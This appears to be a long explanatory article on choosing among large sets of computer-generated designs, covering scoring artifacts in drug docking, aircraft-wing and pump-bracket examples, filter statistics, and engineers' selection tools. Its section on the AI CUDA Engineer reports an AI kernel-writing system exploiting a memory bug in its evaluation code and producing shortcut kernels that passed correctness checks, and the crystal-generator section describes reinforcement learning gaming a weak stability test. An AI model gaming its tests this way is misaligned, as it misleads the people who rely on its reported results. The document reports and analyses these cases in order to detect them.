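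Lyu and colleagues explain the pattern with a calculation. If 0.001 per cent of molecules are artifacts, a library of one million contains 10 of them and a library of one billion contains 10,000. If artifacts outrank everything else and chemists test the top 100 molecules, artifacts take up 10 of the tests for the smaller library and all 100 for the larger one. The evaluator's accuracy and the artifact rate are the same in both cases, but the larger library contains more artifacts for the same number of tests.

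If a fraction *p* of *N* candidates have errors large enough to rank them above all the others, those candidates fill a shortlist of *k* once *pN* reaches *k*. For a team that shortlists 20 of 1,000 bracket designs, this happens when at least 2 per cent of the designs have such errors.

Developers can correct a scoring flaw once they know about it. But Lyu and colleagues point out that the artifacts are too rare to appear in the small control screens usually run before a large screen, and that the next protein may produce different artifacts.

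### Picking across rank ranges

Their remedy is to spread the picks over a wider range of ranks. In a simulation, they picked 20 molecules from each of five ranges within the top million: ranks 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000, 10,001 to 100,000, and 100,001 to 1,000,000. For the larger libraries, this cut artifacts from 100 per cent of the picks to between 25 and 50 per cent.

If 1,000 artifacts occupied the first 1,000 places, they would take up all 40 picks from the first two ranges and none of the other 60. Chemists can test molecules this far down the list because, in a library of a billion, the top million may have similar scores and a similar chance of binding, so they give up little by testing the one ranked 50,000th.

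The method doesn't require anyone to know what the artifacts look like. Lyu and colleagues also suggest rescoring the top-ranked molecules with a second scoring function that has different weaknesses. Neither approach deals with the more common problem of molecules that score somewhat too high because docking is approximate. Such molecules are spread throughout the list, so moving down it doesn't avoid them.

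### A larger library that did better

Artifacts at the top don't necessarily make a larger search worse overall. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared two screens against β-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria resist some antibiotics. In the earlier screen, chemists docked 99 million molecules and tested 44. In the new one, the researchers docked 1.7 billion and tested 1,521. The hit rate, the share of tested molecules that worked, doubled, and the hits were more potent and chemically more varied.

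The new screen found about fifty times as many inhibitors, but it involved 35 times as many tests, so much of the increase came from testing more molecules. The doubled hit rate is better evidence that the larger library helped, though the earlier rate came from only 44 tests. If the true hit rate were 10 per cent, a sample of that size would contain four or five hits on average, but chance could easily produce two or seven. When the researchers drew smaller samples from their 1,521 results, the hit rate stabilized only after several hundred tests.

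They also found that hit rates and potency rose steadily with the docking score, so the score was informative over a wide range, as the light-tailed model predicts. Lyu and colleagues found the artifacts concentrated in a thin slice at the top, and a team that tests 1,521 molecules has more chance to get past that slice than one that tests 44.

### A test with aircraft wings

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to mechanical design. In this benchmark, software searches for an aircraft wing with a high ratio of lift to drag by varying 38 features of the wing's shape. A surrogate model estimates the ratio in about a second. A high-fidelity airflow simulation checks the estimate and takes about 30 processor-core hours. Each run allows up to 4,096 surrogate estimates and 32 simulations.

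One of the methods they tested, which a team short of time might use, completes the search with the surrogate alone and then simulates the 32 best distinct wings in order of their surrogate scores. A second method starts with the same kind of list but uses each simulation result to choose which wing on it to simulate next. A third uses the results to change the search so that it generates different wings. They ran each method ten times at each of three loads and counted how often the simulation returned a valid score.

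| Method | Simulations with a valid score (low, nominal, high load) | Runs with at least one valid wing (low, nominal, high load) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the surrogate's top 32 | 0%, 26%, 37% | 0, 4 and 5 of 10 |
| Use results to reorder the list | 0%, 27%, 35% | 0, 4 and 5 of 10 |
| Use results to change the search | 4%, 77%, 77% | 6, 10 and 10 of 10 |

At low load, the simulation couldn't score any of the 320 wings that the first method selected. At nominal load, about 83 of the 320 (26 per cent) were valid, and all of them came from four of the ten runs, about 21 from each. Wings on the same list evidently tended to succeed or fail together, which explains why reordering helped so little.

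When the designs the surrogate ranked highest did work, their average lift-to-drag ratio was 33.2 at nominal load and 32.1 at high load, slightly better than the 33.0 and 31.6 from the method that changed its search. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the surrogate's training data, which contained only simulations that had worked. The surrogate often predicted strong scores for shapes that the simulation couldn't handle. At low load, classifiers that the team trained on earlier data to predict failures did no better than guessing.

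Many simulations failed because the program couldn't build a mesh around the wing, and others because it ran out of time, so a failure doesn't prove that the wing is bad. The team tried a different mesh setting on 1,913 shapes that had failed at meshing and got acceptable meshes for 605. So the percentages measure how often engineers could verify the top of the list with one particular set-up, not the optimizer's curse directly.

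Some individual results do look like the curse. In one nominal-load run, where an AI agent directed the search, the surrogate predicted a ratio of 32.76 for the first wing and 35.70 for the second. The simulation gave 32.06 and 33.15, so the second wing was better by 1.09 rather than the predicted 2.94. The paper presents this run as a selected example, so we can't infer the typical size of the overstatement from it.

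### What carries over to a bracket

The principle behind the docking results also applies to mechanical design. If engineers inspect a fixed number of top-ranked candidates, rare gross errors can take up more of their time as the full list grows. Good average accuracy doesn't rule this out, because an error that occurs once in a thousand candidates barely affects the average.

The docking numbers don't apply to brackets. At an artifact rate of 0.001 per cent, a set of 1,000 brackets would have only a 1 per cent chance of containing an artifact. Evaluator exploits are probably much more common than that in generative design, because a docking library is fixed before anyone scores it, while a genetic algorithm copies and modifies its high scorers. One bracket with a faulty stress calculation can therefore leave hundreds of descendants with the same fault. The lists of wings that failed together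 are consistent with this, although Yang and colleagues didn't trace each design's ancestry.

Picking across rank ranges also sacrifices more for an engineer than for a chemist, who can go down to rank 50,000 without giving up much. In the invented set of 1,000 brackets with normal errors, the winner actually saves 46 grams on average, the bracket ranked 100th saves about 18, and the 500th saves almost nothing. An engineer going down the list would soon reach heavier parts. If the candidates are related designs, those a little further down may have the same fault anyway, so the engineer would do better to sample from separate runs or visibly different families of shapes.

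The picks also serve different purposes. A drug team that tests 100 molecules can be pleased with 30 hits because laboratory tests identify the other 70 as misses, while a company that issues one bracket needs that bracket to work. Spreading the picks can therefore improve selection, but it does not replace a thorough approval process.

A low-ranked design may still help an engineer notice what the evaluator left out. The bracket with the diagonal rib ranks well below the winner because it weighs 60 grams more. An engineer who opens only the top 20 brackets probably won't see a rib. Opening a few of the heavier ones as well may lead them to wonder what the rib is for and think of the hose.

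## Automated filters between the generator and the engineer

Filters are automated tests that remove candidates before an engineer sees them. The candidates left after scoring and filtering form the shortlist, and an engineer who works from it relies on every earlier test. For example, the 20 best-scoring brackets may all rank highly because of the same faulty stress calculation, and an engineer could then spend nearly seven hours inspecting designs that share one error.

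### From 10,000 brackets to 20

In the hypothetical sequence below, software narrows 10,000 pump bracket designs to 20. Finite element analysis, the slowest test, comes last because running it on all 10,000 designs, at 10 minutes each, would take about ten weeks of continuous computing.

| Step | Time per bracket | Total time | Brackets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry and rule checks | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 6,000 |
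| Surrogate score | 0.1 seconds | 10 minutes | 600 |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 0.1 seconds | 1 minute | 60 |
| High-fidelity check | 10 minutes | 10 hours | 20 |

Geometry and rule checks remove brackets with misplaced bolt holes, walls thinner than the workshop's minimum, or material where the hose should go. They measure the shape directly, so they rarely misapply their rules. But they can't measure a bracket's strength, and without a rule requiring room for a spanner, they pass brackets whose bolts a technician can't reach.

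*Filtering and Hit Picking*, a docking laboratory's working guide, gives examples of such rules. The usual procedure removes molecules that fail to form certain hydrogen bonds, and molecules whose similarity to a known active one exceeds 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical. If too few molecules remain, the guide suggests loosening the filters or starting with more molecules. The thresholds therefore depend partly on how many molecules the chemists want to look at, so passing the filters may mean less in one project than in another.

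The surrogate score removes brackets that look too heavy or too weak, but it can be badly wrong about unusual shapes. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) used a surrogate to search for patterned metal surfaces that let some radio frequencies through and block others. Their solver took one to ten minutes per design. A surrogate takes milliseconds, but producing its 10,000 training examples took about two months. A search guided only by the surrogate succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. When they estimated how far to trust each prediction and also used the solver, the success rate rose above 50 per cent, with about a tenth of the computing that the solver alone would have needed.

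One of their estimates of trust can be used as a test on its own, and it takes little compute. Let *R* and *T* be the complex numbers that describe the reflected and transmitted waves. Physics requires that 1 + Re(*R*) = Re(*T*) and Im(*R*) = Im(*T*). The surrogate predicts *R* and *T* without enforcing these equations, so a large violation suggests that the prediction is wrong. If a bracket surrogate predicted the forces at the bolts, an engineer could similarly check that they balance the 300 newtons from the pump. Even if they do, the surrogate could still be wrong about the stress in a thin arm.

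To remove near-duplicates, the software groups similar brackets and keeps the best-scoring one from each group. Otherwise, ten slightly different copies of one bracket could fill half the shortlist. The step takes little computing, but it can eliminate every design in a group. Suppose the best-scoring bracket has an arm so thin that the surrogate scored it too high. The high-fidelity check rejects that bracket, but the software has already discarded the sturdier ones in its group. Keeping two brackets per group would reduce this risk but add 10 hours of solver time.

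The high-fidelity check removes brackets that the surrogate overrated, and it takes most of the computing time. The 240-gram bracket without its diagonal rib still passes all four steps, because none of them includes the pull on the hose.

That leaves 20 brackets for the engineer. In the docking guide, too, people finally review what remains. Chemists mark each molecule as viable, deleted or purged. Their list of chemical groups to avoid, based on laboratory experience, includes thiophenes with a question mark.

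### How many of the survivors are sound

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 brackets are sound, meaning that they would meet every real requirement. A filter that passes 90 per cent of the sound brackets and 2 per cent of the unsound ones leaves 90 sound brackets and 198 unsound ones. The filter classifies 98 per cent of the brackets correctly, but only 31 per cent of the brackets it passes are sound, because the original set had 99 unsound brackets for every sound one.

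If a filter passes a fraction *a* of the sound candidates and *b* of the unsound ones, then

odds of soundness after filtering = odds before × *a*/*b*.

Here *a*/*b* is 0.9/0.02 = 45, so the filter turns odds of 1 to 99 into 45 to 99. An engineer can't judge a shortlist from the filter's error rates alone, because the result also depends on how many of the original candidates were sound. If only 10 of the 10,000 brackets had been sound, the same filter would have left 9 sound and about 200 unsound, and 4 per cent of the survivors would be sound.

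A second filter with the same rates multiplies the odds that a bracket is sound by 45 again, provided its errors are independent of the first one's. This means an unsound bracket that passed the first filter is no more likely than any other unsound bracket to pass the second. Together, the two filters pass 81 sound brackets and about 4 unsound ones, so 95 per cent of the shortlist is sound. If the second filter makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes the same 288 brackets.

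Real filters probably fall somewhere in between. In the table, the second filter judges some share of the first filter's survivors the same way the first did, so it passes them, and it judges the rest independently.

| Survivors passed automatically | Sound brackets left | Unsound brackets left | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| 10% | 82 | 23 | 78% |
| 50% | 86 | 101 | 46% |
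| All | 90 | 198 | 31% |

With a 10 per cent overlap, about 20 of the 23 unsound brackets pass both filters because of their shared blind spot. A third filter with the same blind spot would remove nearly all of the other three and none of the 20.

The filters in the bracket sequence overlap a good deal. The surrogate was trained on finite element results, so it reproduces some of the solver's errors, and both use the same loads. A beam calculation by hand would depend less on the mesh, and the engineer doing it might also ask which other forces act on the pump.

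### A second scoring method for molecules

Some direct evidence on independence comes from docking. Lyu and colleagues suggested rescoring top-ranked molecules with a method that has different weaknesses. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in a study that the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments described in *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024).

Researchers rescored more than 1,400 molecules that chemists had already made and tested after the larger β-lactamase screen. They used FACTS, a method that treats the effect of the surrounding water differently. When they plotted the new scores against the original ones, most of the true hits fell into one cluster. Of the 268 molecules outside it, 262 showed no activity even at a high concentration, so a filter based on FACTS would have wrongly rejected the other six.

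The team then applied the method to nine other targets, where it flagged 7 to 19 per cent of the top-ranked molecules as likely artifacts. For six targets, none of the flagged molecules that chemists had tested was a strong hit. For each of the other three, the method flagged one potent molecule.

The team already knew the activity of the molecules in these tests. For a stricter test, the team took 128 very high-scoring molecules that nobody had tried against β-lactamase, sorted them with FACTS, and had all of them made. None of the 39 flagged molecules worked, while 51 of the other 89 did. Molecules that clump together can produce false hits with this enzyme, so the team also checked the ten most potent molecules for clumping and found it in only one.

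FACTS kept all 51 working molecules and removed 39 of the 77 that didn't work, raising the share of working molecules from 40 to 57 per cent. That is a useful gain, but FACTS still passed about half of the molecules that didn't work, while the invented bracket filter passed only 2 per cent of unsound brackets. Both methods may rate many of the 38 molecules that FACTS missed somewhat too highly.

The team also tried two slower methods. GBMV flagged at most 24 of the artifacts, along with nine working molecules, so it did worse than FACTS on both counts despite taking more computing time. AB-FEP flagged 37 artifacts and no working molecules. Practical Fragments notes that the team had tested this cross-filtering with only one docking program, DOCK, though it will probably work with others.

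### Training a generator to pass the filters

Unlike a docking library, a generator may change in response to the filters, which can make a filter's past error rate misleading. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the change can be.

One program proposes crystal structures for new materials. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which gives each output a score, called the reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A standard benchmark then counted the crystals that were unique within the set, absent from a database of known materials, and metastable, meaning close enough to stable that they might persist.

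The stability test compares a crystal's energy with that of the lowest-energy known combination of competing materials made of the same elements. A crystal passes if its energy is at most 0.1 electronvolts per atom higher. If the database contains few competing materials, the test is weak and easy to pass.

Training raised the share of crystals that passed all three tests from 13.4 to 45.5 per cent. However, the reward and the benchmark both favoured novelty and uniqueness and used the same reference data for stability. The learned model that calculated energies for the reward was also one of three in the benchmark. To check part of this overlap, Prakash and colleagues left novelty and uniqueness out of the reward. The share still reached 39.3 per cent, so about 80 per cent of the gain didn't depend on rewarding those two properties.

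Density functional theory (DFT), a slower quantum-mechanical calculation, was the only check not used in any reward. For crystals with enough known competitors, DFT results matched 63 of the 67 stability predictions that the team spot-checked across several versions of the generator, including 20 of 22 for the final version. This is good evidence that the gain wasn't mainly due to errors in the learned energy model.

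An earlier training run had gone wrong in a way that the energy calculations couldn't reveal. Of the 939 crystals from that run that passed all the benchmark's tests, 502 (53.5 per cent) were single elements in new packings, such as magnesium with its atoms stacked differently. Although nobody would call these new materials, they counted as metastable, unique and novel because a pure element has few recorded competitors and no database entry matched the new packing. The team ran 20 of them through another research group's evaluation software, and 16 passed. Both programs used a definition of discovery that had no rule about single elements.

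Before training, such packings made up only 2 per cent of the crystals that passed, so a team that measured the filters then would have had little reason to worry. A second generator produced no passing single-element crystals before training, but after training it produced 104 for every 1,000 crystals it generated.

An earlier precaution had contributed to the problem. The team had decided neither to reward nor to penalise crystals with few known competitors, because their stability scores were unreliable. Training then raised this group's share of all crystals from 19 to 58 per cent. After the team added a penalty for single elements, single elements fell to 0.4 per cent of the passing crystals.

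Like the other tests, even DFT could not settle whether crystals with few known competitors are stable. It agreed with the learned model on 19 of 21 such crystals, but its reference data lacked the same competing materials, so the agreement supports only the energies. Almost a quarter of the final generator's passing crystals belong to this group.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Filters can also fail because of a bug in the test. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 20 February 2025) describes a Sakana AI system that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Language models propose many versions of a kernel. The system compares each version's output with that of a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and uses the fastest correct versions to guide the next round.

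In its report, the company claimed that its kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. It claimed speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations, such as multiplying by a diagonal matrix. It also released over 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

Outsiders soon examined the kernels and failed to confirm the claimed speedups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user with finding that some kernels had cheated the evaluation. By 24 February, Sakana AI had acknowledged the problem. In a statement quoted by *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

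Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the 250 tasks, describes one such exploit in *KernelBench v0.1*. The kernel does nothing, but the evaluation code reads its output from reused memory. If that memory still holds the correct answer, the kernel passes.

The company published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, that September. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the more than 80 tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Both figures are averages from a new run, so they don't directly correct the original median of 1.52.

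One excluded task was diagonal matrix multiplication. The reference program multiplied the full matrices, although it only needed to multiply each row by one number. A kernel could therefore give the right answer and run 51 times faster, mostly because the reference was so slow. On another task, a kernel ran about 124 times faster by returning 1.0 instead of computing softmax, which converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each list had only one number, so the answer was always 1. Fixing the memory bug would not have removed either kernel, because both gave correct outputs.

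All 17,000 kernels in the release had passed the same evaluation. A bug in that evaluation could affect any number of them, so the size of the release was no evidence that they worked. The outsiders were useful because they examined the code and the timings separately.

In the revised system, language models screen kernels before the hardware test, which takes at least a minute per kernel. The models judge eight kernels at a time, and the system tests the four they rate highest. On sets of 30 kernels, balanced between correct and incorrect ones, the three types of check were between 73 and 82 per cent accurate. If a filter that was 80 per cent accurate on both sound and unsound brackets screened the 10,000 brackets, it would pass 80 sound ones and 1,980 unsound ones, so only 4 per cent of those it passed would be sound. Correct kernels are probably much more common than sound brackets are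 in that example, so a moderately accurate filter can save a lot of hardware time.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) combines three tests for different flaws. The first flags kernels that run faster than the hardware allows. The second uses a language model to check the code for shortcuts, such as skipped steps or a stored answer. The third rejects kernels that only call existing library functions. The hardware limit caught few kernels, because most kernels with shortcuts were not fast enough to exceed it. Assuming the language model labelled the code correctly, omitting its review would have inflated one set-up's average speedup from 2.85 times to 5.34. Omitting the library test would have raised another set-up's average from 1.27 to 2.28.

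A physical limit would be even weaker for the bracket. A plain aluminium bar that carries 300 newtons over 10 centimetres, at a stress of 100 megapascals, weighs less than a gram. A limit based on that bar would catch a gross error in the mass, but not a 240-gram bracket that lacks a rib.

### Sound designs that filters reject

The first bracket filter removes 9,712 candidates, of which 10 are sound. A second independent filter removes another 9 sound ones. If five independent filters each pass 90 per cent of the sound brackets, 59 of the original 100 sound brackets survive. Adding independent tests raises the share of sound designs on the shortlist, but it also discards more of them.

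Engineers can discover an unsound bracket on the shortlist when they inspect it, but they normally don't find out when a filter has removed a sound one. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) call the failures of screening "by construction, invisible" in *Innovating with Generative AI*, a review of how companies develop new products. Wu and colleagues could count wrong rejections only because chemists had made and tested molecules that the new filter flagged. A team has to examine some of its rejects to get a similar count, but in the bracket example a random sample of 100 would probably contain no sound brackets.

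Strict filtering on one property can remove most of the designs a team wants. Prakash and colleagues had their untrained generator produce 47,795 crystals and kept the 2,500 with the best stability scores. Only 7.7 per cent of these passed the full benchmark, compared with 13.4 per cent of an ordinary sample. The selected crystals were more often metastable, but the share of novel crystals dropped from 82 to 12 per cent. At the ordinary rate, about 6,400 of the 47,795 crystals would have passed, or fewer if many were duplicates, but the selection kept only 192 that did.

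Broad rules can also exclude good materials. In another run, the team penalised every crystal with few known competitors, which also eliminated the single-element exploit. Training then produced 841 passing crystals, compared with 1,138 under the narrower rule. Most of the difference was crystals whose stability can't be determined from the available data, so nobody knows how many good materials the broad rule excluded.

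A company might instead train a filter on its engineers' past decisions. De Freitas and colleagues warn that such a model copies the criteria of the people who made those decisions, including unstated ones. If the engineers always rejected lattice-like brackets because the old workshop couldn't make them, the filter would go on removing them after the company bought a 3D printer. The mistake wouldn't show up in the records, because nobody built and tested the rejected brackets.

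Software can save review time without making the final rejection. *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening* examines 153 idea contests. A combined model cut the number of submissions to review by 28.4 per cent, mostly by reweighting the experts' scores to match sponsors' preferences.

A written explanation can make people less careful when they review a recommended rejection. De Freitas and colleagues describe a field experiment by Lane and colleagues (2026) in which evaluators received pass or fail recommendations from an AI system. Adding a rationale made evaluators more likely to comply, especially with rejections, but no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The effect was strongest for borderline cases. Recommendations without a rationale improved decisions compared with people working alone, so the experiment doesn't show that automated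 screening is harmful in itself.

The sequence rejects some sound designs, including the bracket with the diagonal rib. That bracket meets the mass target, but the surrogate step keeps only the 600 best-scoring brackets and drops it for its extra weight. If the software stores the rejected brackets and records which test removed each one, an engineer who later thinks of the hose can add the sideways load and rescore them without rerunning the generator.

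## How engineers choose from large sets of designs

If the filters leave 20 brackets, an engineer can open all of them. But filters apply only the criteria that someone has already written down, and engineers often discover what they want by looking at designs. So they may ask for a few hundred brackets, including some the filters rejected, and narrow the set themselves.

For the pump bracket, an engineer might sort the designs by mass, set limits on cost and stress, group similar shapes, compare a few side by side and then inspect one or two. If the engineer spends 30 seconds on each of 60 brackets, another 10 minutes on each of six and another hour on each of two, the job takes three and a half hours. All 60 brackets count towards coverage, but 30 seconds is only enough to notice an odd shape, not to work out which loads are missing.

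### Tools for narrowing a set

In 2018, Matejka, Glueck and colleagues at Autodesk described a tool for this kind of search in *Dream Lens*. To test it, they generated stands that raise a computer monitor 80 mm above a desk. They varied two loads and two solver settings, and saved the shape after each of 74 steps. They reported 16,800 designs, although the factors they list multiply to 16,650. Generating the designs took four days on ten graphics processors.

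Successive steps looked almost alike, so the team kept six from each run. They also removed extreme outliers, which left 1,242 stands to display.

The screen shows thumbnails on one side and plots on the other, with one dot for each design. When a user selects a range of weights on a plot, the thumbnails of designs outside that range disappear. Once fewer than 100 designs remain, the thumbnails become 3D models that turn together.

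Users can also stack the models into a single translucent image. The software gives the *n*th layer an opacity of 1/*n*, so that every design contributes equally. Clicking on the stack with a "chisel" removes every design that has material at that point, and another tool keeps only those designs. An engineer could click where the diagonal rib should be to find every bracket that has one, but would only have a reason to do so if they had already thought of the pump's hose.

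People who can't state their criteria can give examples. The user marks some designs as liked or disliked, and the software gives more weight to the properties for which those designs have similar values. It then ranks the rest by similarity. One designer was amazed that the ranking reflected a quality they called "branchy", though none of the eight properties it used measured branching directly.

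Six people who had never used generative design software each completed ten search tasks with the tool, and no task took longer than 95 seconds. Seventeen professional designers also tried it in one-hour sessions. Some liked seeing so many variables, while others found too much competing for their attention. The sessions tested whether people could use the tool and liked it, but not whether they chose good designs.

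Matejka and colleagues also describe a search for unusual designs that turned up lopsided monitor stands that looked likely to tip over. The simulation had fixed their feet to the desk, so they could not tip in the model. The researchers note that these stands would work if bolted down. Few people do that, however, so someone who chose by weight and strength alone could end up with a stand that falls over. A quick look at the shape is a better check for this problem than the numbers.

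Users found the remaining outliers some of the most interesting designs. By the listed factors, the outlier rule had already removed about 100 others.

### Grouping by similarity

Sorting by mass puts near-copies next to each other, so an engineer can look through dozens of brackets without seeing a new idea. In *Optimizing designer cognition relative to generative design methods*, Botyarov (2023) combined two established techniques, Gower distance and partitioning around medoids, to show fewer designs while keeping their variety.

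Gower distance measures how different two designs are when some of their properties are numbers and others are categories. For *p* properties, the usual form is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = (1/*p*) Σ *δ*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

For a numeric property, *δ*ₖ is the difference between the two designs' values divided by the property's range across the whole set. For a categorical property, it is 0 if the designs match and 1 if they don't. The distance therefore lies between 0 and 1.

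Suppose the brackets' masses span 120 grams, and the software also records the manufacturing method and whether there is a diagonal rib. The 240-gram bracket without a rib and the 300-gram bracket with one are both milled. They differ by 60/120 = 0.5 in mass, 0 in method and 1 for the rib, so their distance is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The distance between the ribbed bracket and another milled 300-gram bracket, which has thick arms and no rib, is 0.33, although it would be 0 in a grouping based on mass alone.

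Partitioning around medoids then picks *k* designs to represent the set. It assigns every design to the nearest representative and adds up the distances. It tries replacing a representative with another design, keeps the swap if the total falls, and stops when no swap lowers it. Each final representative, called a medoid, is a real design that an engineer can open, whereas an average of several brackets might not be a shape anyone could make.

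A medoid is typical of its group, whereas the near-duplicate filter in the earlier bracket sequence kept each group's best scorer. Showing medoids should make it less likely that a bracket with one badly overestimated score represents its group. It also makes the engineer less likely to see the group's best bracket, so the software should let the engineer open the group's other brackets.

The method can use only properties that the software records. If the software doesn't record whether a bracket has a rib, the ribbed brackets may still form their own group because they differ in surface area or mass, but they may also be grouped with other heavy brackets. Even if it does record ribs, a small family of ribbed brackets may not get its own medoid when *k* is low.

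### How many designs to show

Botyarov and Gallegos (2025), in *Generative Design Solution Space Parsing*, tested this approach with 49 participants, varying how many designs people saw and which of seven filters the software used to group them. Each participant used two of the filters for seven rounds of selection each, a total of 686 rounds if everyone finished. The researchers evaluated workload, performance and the participants' experience of choosing.

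Mental workload was lowest when participants saw between 10 and 100 designs, according to Botyarov's dissertation on the experiment. But participants' ratings suggested that their confidence and satisfaction could fall as the selection got smaller. Because of those ratings, Botyarov recommends showing at least 50 designs, rather than 10, and no more than 100, grouped by all their properties.

The reported findings don't show whether participants caught flawed designs, and workload is a poor substitute. Someone who stops to ask about the hose does more work than someone who accepts the first attractive bracket. Confidence is also a poor substitute, because people may feel surer of a choice after seeing 50 alternatives, even if all 50 fail to account for the same load.

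The recommendation also concerns browsing rather than inspection. At 20 minutes each, inspecting 50 to 100 brackets would take 17 to 33 hours.

Choice overload is the difficulty or dissatisfaction that people can experience when they have too many options. Some of the design research on it comes from architecture. For a doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University, *Bridging the gap between design space exploration and generative design interfaces*, ten designers each worked with 1,000 generated versions of an apartment building, printed on index cards. They repeated the same cycle of tasks and recorded their decisions by where they placed the cards. In *Making Sense of Design Space*, Shireen, Erhan and colleagues (2017) studied how nine designers arranged their workspace when given a large gallery of alternatives.

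These experiments describe how people cope with a large set of designs, but they don't compare it with a small one, so they can't show how much worse the choices become. The card arrangements suggest it would be useful for bracket software to let engineers keep rejected designs in a labelled pile, so they can return to them when a new requirement comes up.

### Choosing by figures and by appearance

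Engineers may choose a different design when they see performance figures than when they see a picture. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, tested this with 156 students, 29 of them drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 taking an engineering design course. The students chose the best drone for a task from sets of 2, 8 and 16 AI-generated designs. They saw each set as 3D pictures, as performance figures with charts, and as both together.

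To decide which drone was best, the researchers used a flight simulator and TOPSIS, a method that ranks designs by how close they are to an ideal design and how far they are from the worst one. They gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost. Effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so lift counted in two of the four measures.

Participants most often picked the best drone when they saw only the numbers. They were less accurate when they also saw pictures, and least accurate when they saw only pictures. Among the hobbyists, however, the difference between numbers alone and numbers with pictures was not statistically significant for the set of 16.

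Seeing pictures made people more likely to choose symmetrical drones. In the two-drone problem, 155 participants chose the better but odd-looking design from the numbers alone. When they could also see a picture of it, 55 of them switched to the conventional one. One participant wrote of another high-scoring design, "I don't think it would actually work in real life".

That participant may have been biased against an unfamiliar shape, or may have noticed something real. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can show things their simulator leaves out, such as how easy a drone is to service or how it handles a crosswind. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations, because it counted an answer as correct only if it matched the simulator's ranking. This scoring also gave an advantage to participants who relied on the figures, which came from the same simulator.

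If researchers ran this experiment on the pump bracket, the correct answer would be the 240-gram design without the rib. An engineer who chose the 300-gram design because it looked stronger against a sideways pull would get the question wrong.

The students were also less accurate with larger sets. Nearly all of them picked the better of two drones from the figures, but only 66 of the 156 found the best of 16. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and 6 per cent of the time with 16. Each set also belonged to a different task, and the best drone may have been harder to identify in some than in others. The researchers didn't set out to test set size and say it needs its own study.

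Xu and colleagues nevertheless suggest limiting how many options people see at once, and cite research that puts the limit of working memory at around seven items. This needn't conflict with Botyarov's 50 to 100, because an engineer can scan 60 thumbnails for variety and then compare the performance figures for six. Xu and colleagues also suggest showing the figures first and adding pictures later, so that engineers don't reject an unusual shape before considering its performance. For the bracket, the pictures are at least as important as the figures, because the figures don't cover the hose.

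A striking number can also mislead people. In *Uncovering Generative Design Rationale in the Undergraduate Classroom*, Goldstein, Li and colleagues asked 19 students to choose the best starting point from five generated brackets for hanging a bicycle on a wall. Eight chose an aluminium bracket with a minimum safety factor of 102, which means its material could bear 102 times the highest calculated stress. Nine ranked safety factor as the most important property.

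The assignment called for a lightweight bracket, and a safety factor that high suggests either far too much metal or too small a load. An experienced engineer would want to know which. The students were beginners choosing a design to develop further in an optional exercise, so their answers are weak evidence of how engineers approve parts.

### The engine bracket experiments

The finding that most submitted designs were infeasible comes from a small experiment with Autodesk Fusion, reported in *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Seven people tried to design a light, strong bracket for a ship's engine. All knew how to use design software but were new to its generative feature. They entered the requirements, ran the solver as often as they liked, and picked designs to submit.

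The researchers checked the submissions with finite element analysis and measured their shapes. One participant met both the structural and the shape requirements, another met only the shape requirements, and the other five met neither. Two of those five had more than 30 years of industry experience, while the successful participant was a 19-year-old student with none. Seven people are too few to conclude that experience doesn't help, but familiarity with brackets wasn't enough to meet the requirements.

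Most of the trouble began before there was anything to choose from.

| Mistake in the set-up | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Converting a load into the wrong unit | The bracket is too weak or too heavy |
| Assuming the software splits a load between bolt holes, when it applies the full load to each | The bracket is needlessly strong and bulky |
| Fixing in place the same surface that carries the load | The load has no effect, so the bracket is too weak |
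| Reserving too little space around the bolts | The bolts don't fit |
| Leaving gaps between the blocks that mark the size limit | Material grows through the gaps and the bracket is too big |

If the pump engineer entered 300 newtons for the two pump-side bolt holes together, the software would design for 600. Several participants in the engine study said they weren't sure how the software would divide the load, but only a few found and corrected the mistake.

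Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, repeated the task with 20 mechanical designers. The solver produced about 20 brackets for each designer, who chose three. The researchers scored only the best of the three, giving one point each for passing the stress analysis, correct loads, a reasonable mass, room for the fasteners and an acceptable size.

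Five of the designers worked without help, and all five entered the loads incorrectly. None of their brackets passed the stress analysis, and each scored one point out of five. Choosing more carefully would probably not have helped, because the solver had used the same wrong loads for every bracket on the screen.

The other 15 heard advice from what they thought was an AI assistant, but a person was typing its messages. They averaged 3.5 points, and 11 of their brackets passed the stress analysis. Some of the most useful messages were questions. When the assistant asked one designer how the bolt clearances would affect servicing, the designer realised that a socket wrench wouldn't fit and reserved more space. Another designer remembered that a bracket on a ship has to withstand sideways loads, much as the pump bracket has to withstand the pull on its hose.

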